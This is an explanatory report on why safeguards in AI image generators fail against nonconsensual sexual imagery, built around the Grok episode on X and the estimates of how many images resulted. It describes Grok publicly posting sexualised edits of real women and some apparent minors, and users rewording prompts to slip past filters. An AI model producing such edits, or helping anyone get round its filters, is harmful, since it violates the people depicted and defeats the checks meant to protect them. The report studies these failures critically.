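# Why safeguards in AI image generators fail to stop mass nonconsensual sexual imagery

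## What the images are and how generators are supposed to prevent them

AI image generators make pictures from written descriptions, and many can also alter photographs that users supply. People have used both methods to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The most visible episode began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X had Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into sexualised ones. The large companies that offer generators generally forbid such pictures and enforce the rule with automatic checks at several points between a request and a published image. Each check uses a different kind of evidence, but none has direct evidence that the person pictured did not consent, which is what makes the picture abusive.

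### The terms

Image-based sexual abuse is making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or fabricated. The legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley developed the term to better explain the nature and harm of these abuses, according to Durham University's *Reforming laws on image-based sexual abuse*. Some definitions are broader. Durham University's *Reforming criminal laws on deepfakes and image-based sexual abuse* also counts soliciting such an image, which matters for chatbots because their users only ask for images. The law is unsettled on who creates an image made this way. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which maps the technologies behind the abuse and the laws that address it, finds that several American states punish the "creation" of these images without clearly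 defining who counts as a creator.

Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) refers to nude, sexual or otherwise intimate pictures that someone made or shared without the consent of the person shown. Pictures of this kind made by a model are called AI-generated NCII. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of anyone under 18, regardless of consent, because a child cannot give it. Possessing or creating CSAM is a crime in the United States. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) points out that a developer therefore may not lawfully try to make its own model produce CSAM, even simulated CSAM, to test its safeguards.

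Nudification is the use of AI to alter an ordinary photograph so that the person appears undressed or nearly so. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined public conversations with Grok from February and March 2026 and found that abusive requests were often for a more revealing outfit, a costume or a change of pose, and often came in small steps. A definition limited to nudity would leave out much of what people asked for.

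Newspapers and the public commonly call these images "deepfake pornography". Many researchers avoid the phrase, and McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, object to every part of it. "Deepfake" comes from the abusers; The Hotline's *Guiding the Narrative* traces it to the username of a Reddit account that distributed such images. "Fake" suggests that nothing real happened, while victims describe the images as feeling real. "Pornography" ordinarily refers to legal material that adults consented to make, a point that The 19th (2024) pressed on other news outlets. Campaigners stopped using "child pornography" for much the same reason. McGlynn and Toparlak prefer "sexual digital forgery", but they concede that "sexually explicit deepfake" is easier to understand and use it themselves. The wording also has practical consequences, because someone who thinks of the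 problem as pornography will build a filter that looks for nudity, which will miss a lot of abuse and block a lot of harmless art.

### How a generator and an editor work

A text-to-image model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers feed it a huge collection of pictures with captions and adjust the parameters until the model can produce plausible pictures for captions it has never met. In a diffusion model, long the most common design, the training exercise is a kind of repair: the developers add random speckle to a picture, and the model learns to estimate what they added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure speckle and removes a little at a time, with the written request steering every step. An autoregressive model builds the picture piece by piece instead, predicting each piece from the request and from the pieces already in place. OpenAI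 went from the first design to the second when it built image-making directly into ChatGPT in March 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). (A system card is the document in which a developer describes the risks of a release and the tests it ran.)

An image editor adds the user's photograph to the model's input. The model must keep whatever the request leaves unchanged and invent the rest to match the light, skin tone and posture. A photograph of a clothed person holds no record of the body underneath, so the model invents the body in a nudified picture from what it learned from pictures of other people. For example, according to Ding and colleagues, an early undressing app could not produce images of men because its training pictures were all of women.

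The face, however, is real, and it makes the result a picture of a particular person. Early face-swapping took technical skill and many photographs of the target. Now one photograph of a face and a few keystrokes are enough, according to The Hotline. A stranger can therefore use any profile picture, school portrait or holiday snapshot they can open, even if the person in it has never taken an intimate photograph.

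Developers compete to improve the ability to edit a photo while keeping the people in it recognizable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* advertises more consistent edits that retain more of the original's details. A father who wants to replace the grey sky in a family photo needs this ability, and so does someone who wants to remove a classmate's clothes. A developer can't remove it without losing the product, so it has to judge individual uses, which is the purpose of most safeguards.

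### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

Before anyone uses a generator, its developer can filter unwanted pictures out of the training data, on the theory that a model draws badly what it has rarely seen. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* lists this filtering first among the practices that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends against AI-generated NCII and CSAM. OpenAI filters out explicit material and reports any CSAM it confirms to the authorities. Ding and colleagues note that researchers have found pornography, NCII or known CSAM in several of the general-purpose datasets that developers used for training. But filtering screens only the training data, not future users or the photographs they upload. It also doesn't reliably remove a model's ability to produce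 abusive images, since models have produced CSAM even after such filtering. One likely reason is that a model combines what it learned from separate pictures, and developers won't filter out ordinary ones, such as pictures of swimwear.

Developers can also train the model itself not to produce forbidden images. Some train it to refuse requests for them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes training the model, in the image tool's slower "thinking" mode, to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. Other developers try concept erasure, which changes a trained model's parameters so that it can no longer depict a chosen thing, such as nudity. Safeguards trained into a model stay with it when it is copied. But if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, anyone with the skill can also remove the safeguards through further training.

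When a user makes a request, the input filter comes next, checking the words and any uploaded photograph before the model generates an image. ChatGPT had two such stages in March 2025. The chat model could decline to pass the request on, and separate classifiers could block it once it reached the image tool. One classifier sorted uploads under three labels: no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. OpenAI set it to err towards "child" in doubtful cases, and at launch allowed no edits of realistic photographs of children. A classifier can apply this rule, though imperfectly, because age is partly visible in a face. The adult label shows only that the picture contains an adult, not who she is or whether she knows her photograph is being used.

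Checking the text and photograph separately can miss a harmful request, because a request about clothing and a portrait may each be harmless alone but harmful together. OpenAI lists a combined analysis of the two among the protections in its card for Images 2.5, and gives malicious edits as the reason. Even checking both together may not provide enough context. Fontana and colleagues analysed whole conversations because the harm often depended on earlier messages and could not be inferred from Grok's reply alone.

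The output classifier inspects the finished picture and can withhold it, however cleverly the user worded the request. It overlaps less with the check on requests than one might expect. In a test that OpenAI ran for its April 2026 release, using prompts designed to break the rules, the check on images caught 87% of the forbidden pictures, the check on requests 77%, and the two together 96%. But unless the system compares the finished picture with the upload, an output classifier cannot detect that a woman shown in a bikini was wearing a coat in the original photo.

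When a developer makes these checks stricter, they also wrongly refuse more permissible requests. In the 2025 tests with hostile prompts from outside testers, adding the chat model's refusals to the other filters cut the share of forbidden results from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the refusal rate for permissible requests from about 6% to over 14%. The Next Web reports OpenAI's own figure of more than 3 billion images a week, and at that volume a rise of a few percentage points can frustrate many users. Even a low miss rate can also let through many forbidden images. As an illustration, if one request in ten thousand sought a forbidden sexual edit and the safeguards missed one in a hundred of those, the generator would still produce about 3,000 such images every week.

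Hash matching recognises copies of known images by comparing short digital fingerprints. OpenAI checks every upload against a library from the child-safety organisation Thorn and images its own team has found, and reports confirmed matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Hash matching can't detect a newly generated image until someone finds it and adds its fingerprint to a list, so developers also need classifiers that can detect unseen images, as OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains to outside programmers. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new child sexual abuse material.

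Account limits use a different kind of evidence, a user's behaviour over time. A company can restrict minors, cap the number of requests, require payment or close an account after repeated attempts to make prohibited images. Some people open new accounts after OpenAI bans them, and the company has investigators who look for them. The same model may also be available through a website, a phone app and a reply button, so a limit on one can leave the others unrestricted, as happened with Grok in January 2026.

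Usage rules underlie all of these safeguards. They don't stop anyone by themselves, but they define what the filters should block and give the company grounds to ban users, including developers who build their own apps on its model. The rules bind people who have accepted them, so they have little effect on someone running a downloaded model at home.

The last safeguard is removal after posting, which is the responsibility of the platform hosting the image. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. This is the first safeguard the person depicted can use herself, but she has to find the image before she can report it.

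### Why consent is invisible

Suppose two people upload the same beach photograph and type the same request for a smaller swimsuit. One is the woman in the photograph, and the other is a man who copied it from her profile. A filter that uses only the request and the photograph must treat them alike. Better training will not help, because neither input contains the information that distinguishes the two cases. The company can refuse both people, serve both, or get evidence from outside the request and the photograph.

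Refusing both is reasonable where few people have a legitimate use for the result. OpenAI broadly refuses to generate erotic pictures, and its rules for the video generator Sora 2 limit major changes to a person's appearance, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. For milder images, blanket refusal blocks more legitimate requests. Clothes shops, costume designers and people on holiday all have reasons to change what someone in a picture is wearing, but much of the abuse on X also involved these milder images.

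Outside evidence is hard to get because the person who could supply it is not the generator's customer. The user has an account, accepts the rules and can complain about a refusal, while the person in the photograph has no such relationship with the company and usually doesn't know about the request. OpenAI's policy on public figures leaves it to the person depicted to object. For its earlier DALL·E models, the company tried to block every picture of a public figure. In March 2025 it began to allow pictures of adult public figures, subject to its rules on erotic and other content, and let those who objected opt out. An opt-out helps someone who knows that the tool exists and whose face or name the company can recognise, but it is hard to see how it would work for a private person such as a schoolteacher.

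Companies do sometimes have evidence about consent, however. A social network's operator knows which account posted a photograph and which account asked for the edit. If the accounts differ and the request is to remove clothing, consent is unlikely. This signal would sometimes be wrong, because friends edit each other's pictures as a joke, but no prompt filter has it. A chatbot built into the network can use it more easily than one that receives an uploaded file with no record of who posted it.

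### From face swaps to chatbots

Fake nude photographs of celebrities, made by hand with editing software, circulated on the internet in the 1990s. In December 2017, journalists reported that Reddit users were using a machine learning model to put the faces of famous women onto the bodies of pornographic performers. The community grew past 90,000 subscribers before Reddit, under public pressure, banned it in February 2018. Many of its members moved to a dedicated website.

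In June 2019 a programmer released an app that made fake nude images from photographs of clothed women. Users needed no skill and no collection of pictures of the target. The makers withdrew the app within days, but copies kept circulating. Open-weight image models later gave hobbyists much more capable models to build on, and businesses began selling undressing as a service.

In the best-known case before Grok, sexually explicit generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X in late January 2024. One post drew more than 45 million views before its removal, The 19th reported. The images appear to have come from a chat group whose members used tools including Microsoft Designer, a mainstream consumer program with filters, and reworded their requests until the filters failed to recognise them. After the images had spread, Microsoft changed the tool and X blocked searches for Swift's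 name for two days.

Photo editing then moved into the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already used. ChatGPT added it in March 2025, and OpenAI wrote at the time that without safety controls the tool could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them. Google released its Nano Banana models later that year. OpenAI released its next version in December, and Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) described a race between the two companies amid an internal "code red" at OpenAI. xAI added image editing to Grok the same month.

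Unlike the other generators, Grok was part of the platform where its images were published. Fontana and colleagues divide the older way of making these images into four steps: find a capable tool, get a photograph, generate the image in private, and distribute it elsewhere. Each step took some effort, and the abuser had a little time to reconsider before distributing the image. On X, the tool was built in, the photograph was often already there, and Grok's reply was itself a public post. This makes the output classifier the last safeguard before publication, and the woman in the photograph may first learn of the request when she sees the reply.

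## The case record: how Grok came to post sexualised edits of real people

xAI, which develops Grok, and X Corp., which runs the social network X, were both behind the pictures on X. They became sister companies in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX became the parent of their holding company in February 2026. The most detailed account of what they built is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports on an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. Much of it is based on the companies' own written answers, so it is good evidence of when features launched and how the companies defend themselves, but weaker evidence of how well their filters worked.

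### From a text chatbot to an "Edit Image" button

xAI released Grok in November 2023 and added image generation in August 2024. At first the pictures came from another company's model, and only people using Grok inside X could make them. In December 2024 xAI switched to its own model, Aurora, and also offered it on Grok's separate app and website.

In March 2025 xAI began letting people request pictures by tagging @Grok, the chatbot's account on X, in a public post. About a month later the account could also edit photographs, so a user could reply to a stranger's holiday picture with a request and the altered version would appear underneath it. In July xAI replaced its Aurora model with Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a face the same through an edit. On December 23 and 24, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including those that other people had posted. It took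 users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then download the result or post it on X.

The button probably explains only part of the surge, which began within days of its launch. It sent people to the website, whereas most of the pictures that caused alarm came from the @Grok account, which had been able to edit photographs for about eight months. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the jump in interest to December 31, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. The @Grok account posted about fourteen times as many images in the next nine days as in the nine days before, even though the button was already available for most of the earlier period.

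Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that the content-checking company Copyleaks thinks the trend began with adult performers, who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as marketing. Other users almost immediately made the same requests about women who had not consented.

### Three routes to the same model

By the end of 2025 people could reach Grok's image tools in three ways, which differed in who could see the result.

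| Route | Operator | How people use it | Who sees the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | xAI | Tag the account in a post or reply on X | Everyone who can see the thread |
| Grok on X | X Corp. | Open the chatbot inside X | The user, and anyone with whom the user shares a link |
| Standalone Grok | xAI | Open the separate app or website | The user, and anyone with whom the user shares a link |

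xAI did not think the @Grok route needed its own privacy assessment, because it only combined two existing services, making a picture and posting it. The Privacy Commissioner disagreed, and the combination does seem to be what made the episode so harmful. Besides removing the private step at which an abuser might reconsider, it put the picture under the woman's own photograph, where her friends, colleagues and followers were likely to see it. And because the request was public too, everyone who came across it learned that such requests worked and how to word one.

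On January 5, one woman replied to a sexualised picture of herself, telling Grok to delete it and saying that she had not given permission. She was addressing a chatbot because its account had published the picture.

A person may never find out about a picture someone made of her in the app, and the app and website went on producing sexual content after X had restricted the public account. But a private picture does not by itself attract new users. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) draws a similar contrast. It says the image and video app that the group had complained about the previous summer had some barriers to using real photographs, while the account on X would undress anyone on command in a public feed.

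### The warnings of 2025

Journalists had described the problem eight months before the flood of images. *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025) first reported it on May 6, soon after @Grok gained the ability to edit photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* (Newcombe) reported that the account would not make people entirely nude, but when users asked it to undress a woman, it gave them a picture of her in lingerie or a bikini. The picture usually arrived as a public reply and occasionally as a link to a separate chat. Dozens of people seemed to be doing this at the time, and the practice appears to have caught on first in Kenya.

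When a South African activist asked @Grok for an explanation, it replied that there was "a gap in our safeguards" and that its policies on consent would be reviewed. This reply is weak evidence of what happened inside xAI, because a chatbot can generate a plausible explanation whether or not anyone at the company has investigated. But Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* noted later that month that @Grok had begun refusing such requests after the press report. xAI could evidently block at least some plain requests of this kind in May 2025.

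The block didn't hold, or never covered much. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based largely on accounts from former employees, reports that a June post about Grok's willingness to undress or edit real women drew more than 27 million views. One person who worked on the image generator said that requests to undress someone were common from that spring and estimated that Grok granted about 90% of them. The estimate is one worker's impression of the requests they saw, not a measured rate, but it is hard to reconcile with a working safeguard. The change of model in July may have made matters worse, but it can't be the whole explanation because there were already complaints in June.

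In August, a coalition of fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America also asked authorities to investigate Grok Imagine. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety staff at X repeatedly told management that its AI tools could let users make sexual pictures of children or celebrities. The same staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact, a practical weakness of letting one company's software publish directly to another company's network. Gold reports that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted.

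### The safeguards the companies say they had

xAI and X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner that they had safeguards before the surge in sexualised edits and have kept them since. xAI listed filters on requests and finished images, content moderation, and hash matching against lists of known child sexual abuse material. X Corp. listed its policies, its systems for reporting and removing posts, and penalties for offending accounts. Both had carried out privacy impact assessments. xAI's rules prohibited sexualising children and showing real people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner".

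xAI's safeguards have gaps, although they nominally cover most of the stages at which a developer can stop an abusive picture. xAI's example of its filtering was a classifier that checks for key words such as "child". A man who replies to a photograph of a thirteen-year-old doesn't need to type that word, because the photograph shows whom he means. Hash matching would not catch a newly made picture. The ban on pornographic likenesses does not make clear whether a filter should block an edit that puts someone in a bikini.

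Neither company had a process for checking whether the people in the photographs had consented. This would be difficult for an uploaded file, as the Commissioner accepted. On X, however, the companies had a useful clue about consent, because the network records which account posted a photograph and which asked for the edit.

### A safeguard bypassed, or conduct nobody had blocked?

There is good evidence that users could get the most common kind of picture from @Grok by asking for it directly. The companies say that, as the new editing feature spread, "adversarial users" deliberately circumvented the safeguards by using innocent-sounding words to get explicit pictures. Musk spoke of "adversarial hacking" of prompts. Some people certainly did look for wording that would get past the filters, but this counts as circumvention only if the direct request would have failed.

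The nonprofit AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests to Grok and more than 20,000 of its images from December 25 to January 1. More than half of the images of people showed them in underwear, bikinis or similarly minimal clothing. Gold describes the requests as full of everyday words for women, for putting on and taking off, and for swimwear and clothing. People trying to hide a request from a filter don't usually name the garment, so these users probably weren't trying to hide theirs. Musk was sharing bikini pictures of himself and other public figures, so users had little reason to think that bikini edits were against the rules.

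Reporting on X's January 14 announcement also suggests that the company's rules had previously allowed these edits. X said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". This could describe a repair to an older block, but Conger and colleagues report it as an expansion of the rules to cover something X "would no longer allow". On the same day, Musk posted that Grok, with its adult setting on, was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" (reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, Popular AI, 2026). His description distinguishes real from imaginary people for nudity, but doesn't specify what Grok should do when someone asks to see a real woman in her underwear.

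So the companies' explanation fits some pictures much better than others. xAI's rules forbade explicit pictures of real adults, and @Grok refused full nudity in the spring of 2025, so a user who obtained such a picture from it through disguised wording had bypassed a safeguard. But pictures of real adults in swimwear or underwear, which made up much of the sexualised material, seem to have been available to anyone who asked. Sexualised pictures of children are harder to classify. The rules clearly prohibited them, yet AI Forensics found that Grok had granted some requests to put minors in erotic positions. A safeguard existed and failed, but if it relied heavily on key words, a user might have got past it without trying.

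Former employees say xAI was loosening its rules on sexual material in general. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained a waiver in which staff agreed to work with sexual content, and they report that xAI had stopped advising staff to skip such material when reviewing data to train Grok. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. One of Gold's sources said that Musk told staff shortly before the flood of edits that he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. Three senior safety staff announced their departures around the same time. Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may have talked to both outlets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. xAI did not answer either outlet's questions.

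These accounts make a strong case that xAI chose to be permissive about sex, but they offer much less evidence on whether anyone decided that Grok should undress real women. Perhaps nobody did. A company could produce the same outcome by loosening its filters for imaginary adults, having very few people check the consequences, and connecting the resulting system to a public feed.

### The response, day by day

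X Corp. says it learned of the public concerns on December 28 and started its crisis protocol that day. The two companies began searching for offending posts and prompts. The @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls in sexualised clothing, estimating their ages at 12 to 16. Early on, the media tab, which gathers the pictures an account has posted, disappeared from @Grok's profile, but the account kept granting requests for edits, according to Gamereactor's *Elon Musk's Grok AI removes media tab*.

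Musk's bikini post came three days after the crisis protocol began. On January 1 an xAI employee told a worried user that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. On January 2 @Grok, answering users, posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards" and that urgent fixes were under way. But Musk wrote on January 3 that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, and X's safety account repeated that it removed illegal posts and suspended accounts. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that this first official response included no apology for how Grok worked and no change to it.

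The first substantial limits came on January 8, eleven days after the companies say they became aware of the problem. People without a paid X subscription could no longer make images through @Grok. The number of pictures fell sharply, but the paywall did not restrict what subscribers could request. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that some lawmakers and victims found it "insulting".

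The companies told the Privacy Commissioner that on January 8 xAI also stopped @Grok from answering prompts that would produce sexualised pictures of identifiable people, and that on January 14 it extended the same measures to all users of Grok on X and the standalone app. But X did not publicly announce the block on revealing clothing until January 14. The earlier measure may have covered only more explicit requests, or it may not have worked well enough to announce.

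The January 14 announcement had two parts. The block on @Grok's edits of real people applied worldwide and to paying users, DW reported. X promised a broader block on creating such images only in places where they were illegal, and said that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. According to Futurism, reporters found the next day that the app and website still made nude images of real people, even in Britain. On X, @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still dress women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This is roughly what one would expect from a filter that detects particular garments but not what makes a request harmful.

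X gave its safety staff stricter guidelines on January 16 and 22. By March xAI had closed the Imagine section of the standalone app and website to people who didn't pay, though they could still make a limited number of pictures in the chat section. That month X Corp. told the Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half.

That figure is hard to interpret because X gave no starting number, so outsiders can't tell how many violations remained. xAI gave no figures on how well its measures worked in the standalone app. The count also depends on what is defined as a violation. If a company started treating bikini edits as violations in January, it could record more violations while producing far fewer of the pictures. AI Forensics found that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing fell from over half around New Year to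 nearly 10% by January 13 and 14. That is a much bigger drop than X reported, so X was probably counting something else or comparing different periods.

xAI later told the Commissioner that it had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing. It was also testing a system that takes the context of a request into account. The companies agreed to annual outside audits and regular progress reports, but refused to suspend Grok Imagine until they could demonstrate that the safeguards worked. The Commissioner therefore left the complaint unresolved in June. The same month WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

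### The companies' defence, and what SpaceX told investors

The companies' central argument is that the user makes the picture, and they told the Commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. X Corp. argued that a person who instructs @Grok to edit a photograph initiates the use of the personal information in it and determines the purpose of that use. Both companies added that users made the pictures for "personal" and "artistic" purposes, which would put them outside the privacy law, and that neither company intended to produce sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. The Commissioner rejected this attempt to shift responsibility because the companies built, hosted and profited from the tool. In July 2026 xAI acted on its argument by suing a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating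 nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

SpaceX's AI business gave its fullest public defence on November 23, 2026, when Oregon and Virginia sued. In a statement quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, the company described people "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and said that it "acted promptly" to tighten them. It also said that classifiers screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and every output afterwards. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked several standard protections, including adequate filters on prompts and outputs. Virginia's attorney general wrote in the state's complaint that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

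The statement about classifiers is consistent with the evidence of plain requests. A classifier can inspect every picture and still pass one of a woman in a bikini if its developers set it to look for nudity. The number of filters is therefore a poor measure of how protective they are, and the courts will learn more from the instructions and thresholds that xAI gave the filters.

In its spring 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, SpaceX warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could be "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Gizmodo reports that the company listed "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" among the possible results. SpaceX also said that it could lose access to some markets because of regulators' inquiries, "which has occurred in the past",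 Satter, Wang and Dastin report. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok in January. The company set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026).

The law requires companies to list risks in such filings, so listing one is not an admission of fault. The filing also came after the scandal, so it isn't evidence of what anyone foresaw in 2025. Even so, it describes nonconsensual imagery as a possible result of the product's design, an idea missing from the company's statements about bad actors. The filing is less useful for explaining how so many of these images were made, because people got them by tagging @Grok in a reply, and the requests for swimwear did not depend on Spicy mode.

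### How far the case extends to other companies

xAI's competitors had the means to prevent much of this, and so did xAI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that developers can scan a picture for a child and make the model behave more cautiously when it finds one, at the price of slower responses, more computing and some wrongly refused requests. The other companies have had failures too. Researchers found videos on OpenAI's Sora app of what looked like minors in sexualised clothing or poses. The Taylor Swift pictures of 2024, for which users had to reword their requests, are a better example of circumvention than most of what happened on X.

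We can't infer from Grok's record how often such failures happen elsewhere. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok was "completely unlike" any other service for altering images. It combined permissive rules, automatic publication to a huge audience, and an editor that preserved faces, and we can't determine from one case how much each contributed. A competitor with the same lax filter but no public feed might have produced many abusive pictures without a comparable scandal.

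It would also have left outsiders much less to study. Researchers could examine @Grok because it posted its mistakes in public, while pictures made in a private chat usually come to light only if someone shares them or a victim finds out. When the Privacy Commissioner asked how many harmful or nonconsensual deepfakes the standalone app had made, xAI itself replied that it had no reliable way to tell.

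## Counting the images: what the estimates measured

X did not tell the Privacy Commissioner of Canada how many sexualised pictures were on its network. It reported only that by March 6 it had removed 126 posts as CSAM or NCII after reports from Canadian users. That figure leaves out pictures that nobody noticed or reported, and any that X decided not to remove, so it is a poor guide to how many there were.

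Outsiders worked from the @Grok account's public posts instead. The best-known estimate is in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, which used an AI tool to find sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report, used Google's Gemini model to classify 20,000 images Grok had made for 8,500 users. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed a single day of posts, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article.

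| Estimate | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Dec 29–Jan 8 | 20,000, from about 4.6 million | Realistic picture of anyone in a sexual pose or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | Dec 31–Jan 8 | 525,000, all from Jan 1–7 | Sexualised picture of a woman | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million |
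| Bouchaud | Dec 25–Jan 1 | 20,000 | Person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53%, with no total |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, Jan 5–6 | One day of @Grok's posts | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" picture | About 6,700 an hour |

### From 20,000 images to three million

CCDH's tool flagged 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images, or 64.975%. CCDH applied that share to all the images Grok posted in the period, about 4.62 million, to get its estimate of 3,002,712. Each sampled image therefore represents about 231 images on X. CCDH used the same method to estimate 23,338 images of apparent children from the 101 in the sample.

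Another random sample would have given slightly different numbers. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the sample size. Adding and subtracting it gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true share in about 19 of every 20 samples. For the sexualised images, the margin is 0.66 percentage points, which gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million. For the images of children, the range is about 19,000 to 28,000. The margin is roughly 20% of this estimate, compared with 1% of the larger one, because it is based on a count of 101, which could easily have been 85 or 115 by chance.

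Classifier error matters more for the larger figure. CCDH reports an F1 score of 95% for its tool. This score combines precision (the share of flagged images that are sexualised) and recall (the share of sexualised images that the tool flags). The true number is the flagged number multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If both are 95%, the errors cancel out and the total is 3 million. But a tool with perfect recall and 90.5% precision would also score 95%, and the true total would then be 2.7 million. If the two values were swapped, it would be 3.3 million. This range is about ten times as wide as the sampling error, but even at 2.7 million, 59% of Grok's pictures would be sexualised.

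False alarms distort a count more when the thing being counted is rare. A tool that wrongly flagged one adult in 200 as a child would produce about 100 false alarms in a sample of this size, about as many as CCDH's entire count of 101. To remove false alarms, CCDH had people confirm that the person in each flagged image was clearly under 18, but this review couldn't recover children the tool had missed. The estimate should be about 29,000 if the tool missed one child in five, or about 19,000 if a fifth of the 101 were young-looking adults. CCDH also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, which may have kept some of the worst pictures out of the count.

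Fontana and colleagues show how much human review can change a count of something uncommon. Their model flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations as cases where Grok had granted a request for an intimate image of a real person. A human reviewer rejected 1,117 of them (42%), which lowered the estimated rate from 5.3% to 3.05%. In an earlier check on 200 conversations, the three researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate.

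Bouchaud found far fewer sexualised children than CCDH did. Gemini judged that 2% of the images, about 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but that group includes 18-year-olds and people who were fully dressed. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's 0.5%, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The two studies differ in their dates, definitions and ways of judging age, and any of these could explain the gap. If Bouchaud's share held for all 4.62 million images, the total would be about 7,000.

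Other people often leave out these uncertainties when they repeat the figures. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. But 23,000 is the middle of a range, and CCDH's category includes any realistic picture of a child in swimwear, which many laws would not treat as CSAM. The Privacy Commissioner, who took no position on the exact volume, described CCDH's 3 million images as "sexualized deepfakes", although CCDH had not established how many showed real people.

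### Why the totals differ

CCDH's total is 1.2 million higher than the Times's, mostly because CCDH counted more kinds of picture. Its two extra days explain only about 0.1 million. CCDH included men, and women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample. If the same proportion held in CCDH's sample, leaving out the men would remove roughly half a million. The remaining half a million probably comes from differences in what each counted as sexual. CCDH counted anyone in swimwear, whereas a model that classifies pictures as sexual or not may exclude an ordinary bikini picture. Conger and colleagues called their estimate conservative.

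Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. It is 6,700 sexualised images an hour, well below the roughly 11,400 implied by CCDH's estimate, even though Oh classed a larger share of Grok's pictures as sexualised (85%). Oh's two figures imply about 7,900 pictures of all kinds an hour, while the Times's total, which came from an analytics company that collects posts on X, implies more than 20,000. Perhaps January 5 was a quiet day, or Oh's method missed many posts. These are the main uncertainties, and a confidence interval would not capture them.

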